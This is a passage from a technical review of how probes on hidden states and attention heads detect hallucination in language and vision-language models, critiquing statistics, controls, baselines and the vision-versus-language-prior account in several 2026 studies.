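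Cover pointed out that real classes tend to form clusters and that training methods don't pick a boundary at random, and that his calculation leaves out both facts. Regularisation takes advantage of both. An L2 penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the probe's score must differ by 2 between two groups of examples. If the groups are 1 unit apart along some direction, a weight of 2 is enough, and the penalty is 4λ. If they are only 0.01 apart, the weight must be 200, and the penalty is 40,000λ. Training with the penalty therefore favours large, consistent differences between the classes over small quirks of individual examples.

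Held-out data show whether a probe has merely memorised its training examples. A probe that has memorised coin-flip labels will average 50% on new examples, however many inputs it has. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses 400 examples per model and dataset, each a full hidden state, so only its held-out scores can be informative. A held-out score is a fair estimate of accuracy on new cases of the same kind, provided the test cases are new and nobody used them to make choices. It can still be inflated by dataset shortcuts, which are present in the test cases too.

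### Choosing the best of a thousand heads

Suppose that all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B are useless for detecting hallucinations. A researcher trains a probe on each and tests it on 100 held-out examples, half of them hallucinated. The true accuracy of every probe is 50%, but its measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean, so the best head should score around 66%. About one useless head in 1,100 gets at least 66 out of 100 right by luck, and there are 1,024 of them. With 1,000 test examples the standard error is 1.6 points, and the best head should score around 55%.

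Picking the best of many heads also inflates AUROC. For the same 100 examples, the best of 1,024 useless heads would have an AUROC of about 0.69. If only 10 of the 100 were hallucinated, it would be about 0.80, because a few lucky rankings would then have a large effect. Hallucinated words are a small minority in most captions, so the second case is more realistic for caption probes.

Heads in the same model are correlated, which lowers these figures a little. If the 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent ones, the best would still be expected to score about 63% on 100 balanced examples. Searching over more options raises the figures. Trying ten token positions for every head would give 10,240 candidates, and if they were independent, the best would score around 69%. A best score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many probes were compared and on how many examples. This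 applies to modest results such as the linear-probe accuracies of 57% to 75% that *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) lists for *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of VLMs that answer as if they had used the image.

Researchers can avoid this inflation by using three sets of data: one to train the probes, one to choose the head, and one to measure the chosen head's accuracy. On the third set, the head from the example that scored well by chance falls back to about 50%. A head with a real signal usually scores a little lower there too, because choosing the highest score tends to favor heads that chance has helped. When data are scarce, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice inside each training portion and tests the chosen head on the portion left out.

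The size of the effect varies a lot. Li and colleagues reported 83.3% accuracy for the best head of LLaMA-7B on about 1,200 test answers, where guessing would score 56%. The best of 1,024 useless heads would reach about 61% by luck. Several answers belong to the same question, so they aren't fully independent, but even if they were equivalent to only 160 independent answers, the best useless head would reach only about 69%. So selection can't explain the 83.3%, although it may have raised it slightly.

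Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured the effect for hidden states in text-only models. Choosing layers by nested cross-validation changed the AUROC by at most 0.010. That is reassuring, but they chose among a few dozen similar layers with at least 4,000 examples, which is much easier than choosing among a thousand heads with 100 examples.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that the best-scoring head is where the signal is located. Of the 20 most useful dimensions they found in a hidden state, only 4 were the same across five splits of the data. 100 randomly chosen dimensions, fewer than one LLaVA head outputs, were enough for an AUROC of 0.84. If information is spread this widely in a VLM too, many heads could support a fairly good probe, and small chance differences would decide which one scored highest.

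### How many examples POPE really has

The calculations so far count every example as independent. POPE's 9,000 questions use the same 500 photographs, 18 questions for each. If a photograph is dark or cluttered, the model and the probe may both struggle with all 18, so the eighteenth question adds less information than the first. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent examples:

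N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of questions per photograph and ρ measures how similar the results are within a photograph, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0, POPE has 9,000 independent examples, and if ρ is 1, it has 500.

A test set usually contains a fifth of the data, which for POPE means 1,800 questions about 100 photographs. If ρ were 0.2, these would provide as much information as about 410 independent questions. The standard error of an accuracy of 90% would then be 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 for 1,800 independent questions. The other benchmarks have the same problem. Wang and colleagues use 786 images for M-HalDetect and 1,004 for AMBER, so a fifth of each is about 157 and 201 images.

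Counting repeated measurements as new evidence can make a small lead look certain. Wang and colleagues report that Role-Break outperforms every baseline with p < 10⁻⁹ on a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two detectors over many pairs of scores and calculates how often chance would favour one of them this consistently. They had 24 combinations of model and benchmark. If each gave one pair, the p-value could not fall below 2⁻²⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁸, even if Role-Break won every time. They must therefore have counted something else as separate pairs, presumably the three random splits or POPE's three settings. Role-Break's lead may well be real, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it because these splits and settings reuse the same photographs.

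*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* handles this better because it calculates its margins of error from the 1,000 groups in its test set rather than from the 4,000 individual rows for each model.

Because POPE repeats photographs, splitting its questions at random will put practically every test photograph in training too, and a probe can memorise which photographs lead to errors, as may have happened in HALP. The same question about the same photograph may even appear in more than one of POPE's three settings, so a random split could put it in both training and test. An image-disjoint split, like the one Wang and colleagues used, prevents this by keeping each photograph and all its questions together in either training or test.

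Text datasets need the same treatment. Lee and colleagues used 4,135 answers from TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. They describe their cross-validation folds as stratified, meaning each contains the same proportion of true and false answers. Stratifying doesn't by itself keep all the answers to a question in the same fold.

### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

A probe can score well on held-out data mostly because of what the probe itself learned in training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is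 its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo had sorted words into parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of network did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). For parts of speech, shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% but barely changed accuracy on the real ones (97.2%).

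Some researchers use a simpler control and shuffle all the labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and averages the results. Lee and colleagues also trained probes on random labels, got an AUROC of 0.500 on held-out data, and cite this as one reason to think the signal isn't an artefact. But if the labels are independent of everything, no probe can beat chance on new examples, however much it memorises. The control can detect a leak between training and test data, which would raise the score above 0.5, but it can't rule out that the real labels correlate with something superficial.

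Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding because the test words also occur in training, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. A similar control for POPE could assign a random label to each of COCO's 80 objects and test the probe on new photographs. This would show how well a probe can score just by identifying the object in the question, which matters for detectors such as DHCP that may have learned which objects the questions tend to ask about.

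Controls can also test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when it is inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, on average by 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same control would work for caption probes, because a noun's position alone predicts its CHAIR label fairly well.

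*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether selectivity measures the probe alone. The paper tested a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, which reached 74% accuracy on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that a high control score isn't necessarily due to the probe itself, because the model's activations already identify each word. That objection is fair, but the control still shows that a high score is possible without the property in question.

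*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In its setup, two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident, correct probe makes the message short. The receiver needs the probe too, so the total also includes the bits needed to send it.

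One way to include it is to send the labels in blocks. After each block, both people train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels. If a probe is no better than guessing until it has trained on 100 examples, and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the message takes 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it needs 500 examples to get that good, the message takes about 576 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs five times as many examples.

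Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a two-layer network. At ELMo's first layer, the network was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, while the descriptions took 85 and 470 kilobits respectively. These lengths come from another version of the method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. At the word-embedding layer below, the network was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Of the ten probe designs they tried there, eight were more accurate on the random task, but all ten gave a shorter description for the real task.

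However, a short description doesn't show what the probe detects. The Role-Break probe needed so few examples on POPE's forced answers that its description would probably be short even if the probe mostly detected a conflict with the model's own answer.

An untrained model is a different kind of baseline. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, replaced the weights above them with random ones and trained new probes. Accuracy on parts of speech was 95.7%, compared with 97.8% for the trained model, and the description length was 273 kilobits instead of 209. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the word embeddings and from randomly mixing in the surrounding words. Alain and Bengio had found something similar in image networks. For a VLM, a comparable test would keep the vision encoder and the token embeddings, randomise the decoder, and train the same probes on its heads. If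 the probes still scored well, the decoder's training couldn't be the reason for their accuracy.

### When a linear probe fails and a network succeeds

If a linear probe scores at chance, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Forced answers on POPE give a clear example. Suppose a head outputs two numbers: a, which is 1 if the object is in the photograph and −1 if it isn't, and b, which is 1 if the inserted word is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The inserted answer is right when a and b are equal:

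| Object | Inserted word | a | b | a × b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | grounded |
| present | No | 1 | −1 | −1 | hallucinated |
| absent | Yes | −1 | 1 | −1 | hallucinated |
| absent | No | −1 | −1 | 1 | grounded |

These are again opposite corners of the square. The two numbers completely determine the label, but any weighted sum of them has an AUROC of 0.5 if the four cases are equally common. So a linear probe that succeeds on forced answers must be using activations in which the VLM has already combined the inserted word with either the image's content or the answer it would have given on its own.

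A small neural network could learn to multiply a by b and classify every case correctly, even if the VLM never does the multiplication. Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a network trained on an image's raw pixels can learn to recognise dogs, but it is the network that does the recognising. So a high score from a detector like VIB-Probe, which has 135 million parameters, shows that the answer can be computed from the head outputs, but not that the VLM has computed it. Linear probes reduce this problem but don't remove it, since ELMo's linear probe still got 71% of the random tags right.

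### One direction in three language models

Lee and colleagues tested how complex a hallucination probe needs to be. They used three text-only models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three datasets that contain both factual and hallucinated responses: TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000 examples) and FaithDial (5,848). Each model processed the supplied text, and the probes used the model's hidden state at the last token.

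The simplest signal such a probe can use is the difference between the average hallucinated state and the average factual one:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

A new state's score is how far it lies along this direction. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
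| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing δ | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal is "overwhelmingly dominated" by this one shift. It accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states but 74% of the L2 probe's gain over chance. That is most of the signal but not all of it, and they themselves call the direction necessary but insufficient.

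The result in the last row follows from the algebra and would occur with any dataset, so it doesn't show that the information lies along δ alone. Removing δ gives the two classes the same average in the training data. The gradient of the logistic loss at w = 0 is proportional to the difference between these averages, so it is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best solution, and the probe learns nothing.

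A toy example shows how δ can be necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The class averages differ only in the first number, so δ points along it, and a detector that uses only δ can't remove the noise. A full linear probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover the signal exactly. It still needs the first number, because the second contains only noise.

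To cancel noise in a real model, a probe has to estimate which of about 4,000 numbers vary together. That means estimating about eight million pairs, and the TruthfulQA probes had only about 3,300 training examples. Lee and colleagues tried linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, with the estimates pulled towards a simpler pattern to reduce their error. It reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between δ alone and the L2 probe. So most of the L2 probe's advantage over δ seems to come from cancelling noise well, which is a statistical problem and doesn't require a more complex probe.

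None of twelve alternative detector designs beat L2-penalised logistic regression, and neither did CLAP, a published probe that applies attention across layers (0.928). Averaging the probes from five layers added only 0.002. Regularisation mattered more. In instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty raised a last-layer probe from 0.889 to 0.921. A researcher who compares a new network with a poorly regularised linear probe could therefore report a gain of 0.03 that has nothing to do with the network's design.

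The finding is consistent with VIB-Probe tying with a plain linear probe on the same head outputs. Complex probes should therefore have to beat a linear probe with a tuned penalty and a well-chosen layer, on the same splits. But the finding doesn't show that simple probes suffice everywhere, because the models had no images to process and the datasets supplied the responses. The direction also differs between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question, the similarity was 0.85.

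In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues took the direction derived from TruthfulQA's supplied answers, which works well on supplied text, and applied it to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself. The direction did not separate the model's correct answers from its mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than chance.

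## Visual and linguistic information in the same activations

A well-regularised probe can predict errors on new photographs even when it is unclear what the probe detects. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen counter with a plate and a knife but no fork, and a VLM answers "yes" to "Is there a fork on the counter?" A probe that flags this answer might be detecting that the picture has no fork, or that the model relied on the expectation that a fork goes with a knife. Researchers who can't tell which often blame "entanglement", a word that covers three different problems.

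### Three meanings of entanglement

One problem is that a head adds visual and textual content together. It attends to both image patches and words, so its output is a sum of two parts:

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ (over image tokens) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (over text tokens)

Suppose positive numbers along some direction favour "yes". For the kitchen photograph, the patches might contribute −2 (no fork is visible) and the words +2 (forks are common next to knives). The head's output along that direction is then 0, the same as for a head that carries no information about forks. A probe on the output can't distinguish these cases, but a probe that receives the two parts separately can. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) splits each head's output in this way and weakens heads whose two parts push the answer in opposite directions.

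The split shows which tokens the information came through, but not where it originated. By layer 20, earlier heads may have copied information from the photograph to the word "fork" in the question, so the text part can contain visual evidence. The image part can also contain information that didn't come from the photograph. LLaVA's image patches come before the question, so they can't contain information from it, but the language model's earlier layers may have added information about what is usually on a kitchen counter.

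Another problem is superposition, where features share overlapping directions in one vector. A LLaVA head outputs 128 numbers and may have to encode far more than 128 features. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that links superposition in CLIP's feed-forward layers to the model's failures on combinations of objects and properties.

Suppose a head's output has two dimensions. A visible fork adds (1, 0) to it, and a table setting, which makes a fork likely, adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, 0) scores a fork alone as 1 and a table setting without a fork as 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) work better because they still score the fork as 1 but score the table setting as 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A linear probe can learn these weights if its training data include enough table settings without forks. But if the head carries more features than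 it has dimensions, no weights can cancel all the unwanted ones.

The last problem is that features can be correlated in the data. If a dataset has 100 photographs of kitchens, 80 of them with a fork, and 100 of streets, 5 of them with a fork, a probe for forks that only detects kitchens will get 175 of the 200 right, or 87.5%. It will be wrong about the 20 kitchens without a fork and the 5 streets with one, the only photographs where detecting a kitchen and detecting a fork give different results. This would happen even if the model kept the two features in separate heads, so choosing a better head or direction can't show which feature the probe uses. Someone has to test the probe on photographs that have a kitchen or a fork but not both.

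### Answers about images that aren't there

The most direct way to measure what a model expects is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. Each model, on average, described non-existent visual details more than 60% of the time, without any sign of doubt. They call such an answer a mirage. In the kitchen example, the model would receive only the question and reply, "Yes, there is a fork beside the plate." A mirage can be correct, since the missing picture may well have included a fork.

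Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Part of this is guessing. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But random choice would score 25%, since each question had four options in this test, so the model kept only about 45% of its advantage over chance.

These results concern missing images, but a model could also receive an image, such as the kitchen photograph, and ignore it, giving the same answer it would have given without it. Nobody can tell this from the answer alone, so *Mirage Probes* looks for signs of it in the activations.

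### How Mirage Probes labels and pairs its examples

The researchers ran each question with and without its image and compared the two responses. They labelled the response given with the image as:

- mirage-like, if both responses gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word vectors);
- non-mirage-like, if the model without the image expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer, which a program detected by searching for typical phrases;
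- ambiguous, if the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer or description. They left these cases out.

Neither label depends on whether the answer is right. The mirage-like label doesn't establish that the model ignored the image. If there is a fork on the counter, a model that uses the photograph properly and a model that guesses will both say "yes". The non-mirage-like label doesn't depend on the response with the image. The researchers tried two other labelling rules and kept this one because the probes scored much higher with it, so the scores partly reflect that choice.

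To keep the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers paired examples that had the same photograph and almost the same question. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each question four times. If the five versions produced at least one mirage-like and one non-mirage-like response, the researchers kept one of each. For example, without the photograph, the model might answer "yes" to "Is there a fork on the counter?" but reply "I can't see an image" to "Does the image show a fork on the counter?"

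The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and three benchmarks: VQA-RAD (questions about medical scans), MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA (expert medical questions). A third model and a fourth benchmark gave too few non-mirage-like responses. The paired sets are small, with 738 examples for Qwen and 164 for Ovis, of which only 18 are from MedXpertQA.

The researchers recorded activations at four sites in every layer: the hidden state, the feed-forward output, the combined output of the attention heads, and the output of each head. They mostly averaged these over the response tokens. They also tried the vision encoder and projector but found no signal there. Paired data couldn't have shown one, because both examples in a pair have the same image and the encoder doesn't receive the question. On unpaired data, a probe could have picked up differences between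 images, as *HALP*'s image-only probe did.

### What the probes and the text baseline scored

The researchers trained the probes on pairs but tested them on up to 100 separate, unpaired examples, half from each class, so guessing would score 50%. As a baseline, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the text of the responses. It records which words and two-word phrases occur in each response, estimates how common each is in the two classes, and combines these frequencies into a prediction. These are the accuracies after training on pairs:

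| Model and classifier | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, linear, hidden state | 75% | 65% | 68% | 72% |
| Ovis, linear, attention outputs | 75% | 68% | 70% | 74% |
| Ovis, text only | 62% | 58% | 67% | 65% |
| Ovis, difference probe, hidden state | 97% | 91% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen, linear, hidden state | 72% | 58% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen, linear, attention outputs | 81% | 64% | 69% | 64% |
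| Qwen, text only | 59% | 55% | 45% | 52% |
| Qwen, difference probe, hidden state | 96% | 79% | 76% | 77% |

Across all sites, the linear probes scored between 57% and 81%. Small neural networks did no better overall, and joining all the layers into one long input usually made the results worse.

The accuracies in the attention rows are too high because the researchers reported the best test accuracy among all single heads and combined attention outputs. With so many candidates and at most 100 test examples, luck could explain much of Qwen's 64% on MMMU-Pro, but little of its 81% on VQA-RAD. The 81% may also come from a combined output rather than a single head.

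The text baseline matters most for the unpaired data, where it scored between 67% and 82% and beat the linear hidden-state probe in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen on MMMU-Pro, the text baseline reached 82% and the probe 65%. The test sets weren't identical, so the exact gaps mean little. But someone who had trained only the unpaired probe might have taken its 65% as a sign of a hidden mirage state, even though the words of the response predict the label better.

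With pairs, the text baseline fell to between 45% and 67%. The researchers say that every linear probe did better, but one did not. The probe on feed-forward outputs scored 63% for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the text baseline scored 67%, though that difference is not meaningful with 18 training examples. The researchers conclude that the paired probes detect something deeper than wording.

That conclusion is too strong because a Naive Bayes classifier trained on a few hundred responses is a weak text baseline. Activations averaged over a response also reflect its length, word order and meaning, so a probe could beat the baseline while still depending on the text. A stronger baseline would embed each response with a separate language model and train the same linear probe on the embeddings.

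The baseline also leaves out the question, which is the only input that differs within a pair. Paraphrases that mention "the image" might make the model more likely to detect that the image is missing. A probe could then predict the label from the question's phrasing, which the model still attends to while it generates its response. A classifier trained on the paraphrases alone would test this.

### Is the difference probe circular?

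The best results come from a probe that subtracts the activations without the image from those with it:

Δh = h(image, question) − h(no image, question)

It reached 97% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. The researchers recommend such probes for classifying mirages. But the label also comes from comparing the two conditions, so the probe may be recovering the rule that produced the label.

How circular this is depends on which text the model processed when the researchers recorded the no-image activations, and the paper doesn't specify this. The model may have processed its own no-image response. If so, the average activations would differ a great deal for a non-mirage-like example, where that response is something like "I can't see an image" and the other response describes a counter. They would differ less for a mirage-like example, where the two responses are similar in content and wording. The probe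 would then need to detect little more than the similarity of the two texts, which is what the researchers used to assign the labels.

Alternatively, they may have replayed the response written with the image, but left the image out. The text would then be identical on both sides of the subtraction. That would make the result more interesting but still not independent of the label, because the no-image run contains whatever makes the model generate a statement that it has no image.

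Either way, the difference probe needs a second run without the image. A user who can do that can also have the model generate its no-image response and apply the labelling rule directly. The ordinary linear probes use only the activations with the image, so they are better evidence about what those activations contain, and their results are much more modest.

### One kind of mirage or two

The researchers also propose two causes of mirages. One is a textual bias, where the model answers from the question alone. The other is a spurious image, where the model builds a false visual representation and answers from that. In the kitchen example, the model would say "yes" either because questions about forks usually have that answer or because it formed an internal state like the one a real fork produces.

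Their argument starts from VQA-RAD, where the probes did best. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like responses there answered questions that a person would need the image for, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question text helps Ovis find the correct answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

The average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question typically lowered that probability by about a third. They reason that if the text doesn't help but the model still answers confidently, it must be using an imagined picture.

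But a confident wrong guess from text would look the same. VQA-RAD also includes many yes/no questions, on which two answers often agree by chance. When the researchers trained separate probes on questions that need the image and questions that don't, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They present the two causes as a hypothesis. Testing it would require showing that the model's internal state during a supposed spurious-image mirage resembles its state when processing a real image of the same thing.

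### Different heads for false text and noisy images

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* that truthfulness and visual perception mostly involve different heads. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 examples from AMBER and SEED, a multiple-choice benchmark. They first kept the image fixed and changed the answer text from true to false, and the heads whose outputs changed most were mainly in layer 30. They then compared clean images with noisy ones, and the largest changes were in layer 31. If visual and linguistic information were mixed evenly everywhere, the same heads should respond to a change in either.

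The evidence for this is weak. Layers 30 and 31 are adjacent, at the end of the network, and ranking heads by the raw size of the change favours heads whose outputs are already large. A useful control would be to split the true-versus-false examples in half and check whether both halves yield the same heads. Without it, some of the difference between the two sets of heads could be noise.

The noise comparison may not isolate vision either. To compute the vector they use to strengthen perception, Yin and colleagues pair the clean image with a sentence that lists objects it contains, and the noisy image with a sentence that lists objects it doesn't. For the kitchen, the clean photograph would be paired with a sentence like "The image depicts a plate and a knife" and the noisy one with "The image depicts a fork and a bowl". The resulting vector therefore reflects false text as well as noise.

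Their steering results suggest that the two vectors overlap. They added a truthfulness vector, a perception vector, or both to the most responsive heads while the model generated text:

| Vectors added | Captions with a hallucinated object | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 75.1% |
| Perception only | 42.4% | 81.4% |
| Truthfulness only | 34.2% | 81.7% |
| Both | 30.8% | 81.7% |

On POPE, either vector alone produces almost all of the gain from using both. If the vectors corrected separate faults, one in perception and one in truthfulness, their gains should add up. On captions, however, combining them helps a little.

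*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3-VL-8B. It ranked 1,152 heads twice, first by how well they find a particular image in a long context and then by how strongly they attend to a number hidden among text and images. No head was in the top ten on both lists. The paper treats this as only suggestive because the two tests differ in more than modality. The two rankings also overlap more than the top tens suggest. The best head for images ranked 118th for text, close to the top tenth, and the next two ranked 67th and 66th.

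### Does language override vision?

According to a common account, VLMs hallucinate because language overrides vision. For example, a model may report a fork that isn't in the photograph because its language predictions outweigh the image. If this were generally true, a probe could detect hallucination by measuring reliance on language. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, August 2026) tested the account on attributes such as colour and material.

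They asked three VLMs 10,791 yes/no questions to which the right answer was "no", such as whether a denim jacket is leather. For each question they computed the model's preference for "yes" twice, once with the real image and once with a plain grey one:

δ_vis = logit(yes | image) − logit(no | image)

δ_prior = logit(yes | grey) − logit(no | grey)

A logit is the score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Across the three models, the rank correlation with errors was 0.76 to 0.84 for δ_vis and only 0.07 to 0.18 for δ_prior. The paper concludes that the visual signal explains these errors much better than the language prior does.

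However, δ_vis is simply the model's preference for "yes" when it has the image, and an error here is a "yes". So δ_vis is positive in every error and negative in every correct answer, by definition. When a quantity is above a threshold in exactly a share p of cases, its rank correlation with being above that threshold is fixed:

ρ = √(3p(1 − p))

The published error rates for colour, material and state combine to 25.5%, 26.0% and 36.7% for the three models. From these, the formula gives correlations of 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, exactly the values the paper reports. The correlations therefore contain no information beyond the error rates. δ_vis also isn't purely visual, because the model's preference with the image includes any contribution from the language prior.

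The same problem affects a second test. The team selected 278 cases in which the model favoured "yes" for the grey image and "no" for the real one, and reported that none was a hallucination. But the model answered "no" in all of them, so none could have been a hallucination. The cases show that a real image can reverse the prior, but not how often it fails to do so.

The low correlation for δ_prior is an empirical finding, because the definitions don't force it. The model's answer about a grey square is a poor predictor of which real images it will get wrong. Among individual words, those with a stronger prior for "yes" tended to have more errors for colours (a correlation of 0.42) but not for materials (0.03). On colours, subtracting a multiple of δ_prior from δ_vis cut false "yes" answers by 12 to 17 percentage points. This suggests that the prior plays some part, although a general shift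 towards "no" might have had much the same effect.

The attribute study by Zhang and colleagues weakens the simplest version of the common account, in which a fixed preference for certain words causes the errors. It doesn't establish that vision is the cause. It also leaves out expectations that depend on the picture, such as the expectation that a kitchen will contain a fork, which a grey square wouldn't prompt.

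Other experiments put visual and linguistic information in conflict. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and kept only items on which the model preferred the expected answer without the image. With the image, eleven open models preferred the correct answer in 64% to 82% of cases, so visual information usually, but not always, overrode linguistic expectations.

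They then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted the equation

log-odds that the image wins = a log τ − bπ + c

where τ is the clarity of the image and π the strength of the prior. Both weights, a and b, were reliably positive for ten of the eleven models. A clearer image helps and a stronger prior hurts, and neither effect appears to depend on the other. But together the two explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so most of what decides a particular answer lies elsewhere.

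Vision can also override language when it shouldn't. Lietzow and colleagues gave VLMs a picture of a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. Five models answered such questions correctly 92% to 96% of the time when the picture showed the normal colour, but only 18% to 56% of the time when it showed the wrong one, because they often reported the colour in the picture.

Lietzow and colleagues then switched off 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, chosen because they affected which source the model used. In 68% to 96% of the cases where a model had correctly answered "red", it now gave the colour in the picture. Answers about the picture itself changed in at most 7.5% of cases. They infer that models report what is in the image by default and need particular heads to answer from memory.

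Part of this asymmetry comes from how they chose the heads. They compared two questions about the same picture, so they may have found heads that respond to the word "usually". When they instead kept the question fixed and changed the picture, switching off the selected heads changed up to 41% of the answers about the picture. Vankadaru and DuTell selected heads that favour the image's answer, and removing those heads made the model follow its prior more often. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) likewise found that removing the 50 heads that contributed most to vision made captions more generic. Because the results depend on the question, the picture and how researchers choose the heads, it would be a mistake to explain hallucination by assuming that either the image or the prior usually dominates.

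### What each comparison fails to hold fixed

All these studies try to separate vision from language by changing one and keeping the other the same, but none of the usual methods quite does this.

| Change | What it is meant to isolate | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | expectations from the text | the length of the input, and whether the model notices that an image is missing |
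| Use a grey image | expectations from the text | the correct answer, since a grey square contains no fork |
| Add noise to the whole image | the effect of visual evidence | the visibility of the kitchen as well as the fork |
| Black out the fork | evidence for the fork itself | a fork-shaped outline appears |
| Paraphrase the question | the model's reaction to the same image | the wording, which may trigger a different kind of response |

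An estimate of the language prior made by removing the image depends on whether the model treats the image as missing. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most categories of question when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they said nothing and let it answer as if the image were there.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these changes on POPE. Without an image, seven VLMs scored between 50% and 57%, close to chance. That result alone doesn't prove that POPE tests vision, because the models still scored 76% to 81% with three quarters of the image blacked out. When the researchers blacked out only the object in question, LLaVA-1.5-7B still said that it was there in 87% of cases, down from 97%. A blacked-out fork can still be recognized by its shape, so they also covered the whole rectangle around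 the object, and the figure fell to 71%. When they replaced the object with something unrelated, it was still 63%.

These answers fit neither side of the common account. The model needs the image, because it scores at chance without one. But it often doesn't need the fork to answer "yes", because the rest of the kitchen is enough. The kitchen is visual evidence, but the model learned the link between kitchens and forks in training. A probe for reliance on text would miss such an error, and so would a probe for whether the model used the image at all.

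Vankadaru and DuTell found that blur and noise added to the full-size photograph had almost no effect on three models with a small fixed input size, because shrinking the picture removed most of the degradation. The estimated weight on clarity was between −0.01 and 0.07, but it rose to between 0.31 and 0.33 when they degraded the picture after shrinking it. A researcher who made only the first measurement could easily have concluded that image quality has little effect on these models.

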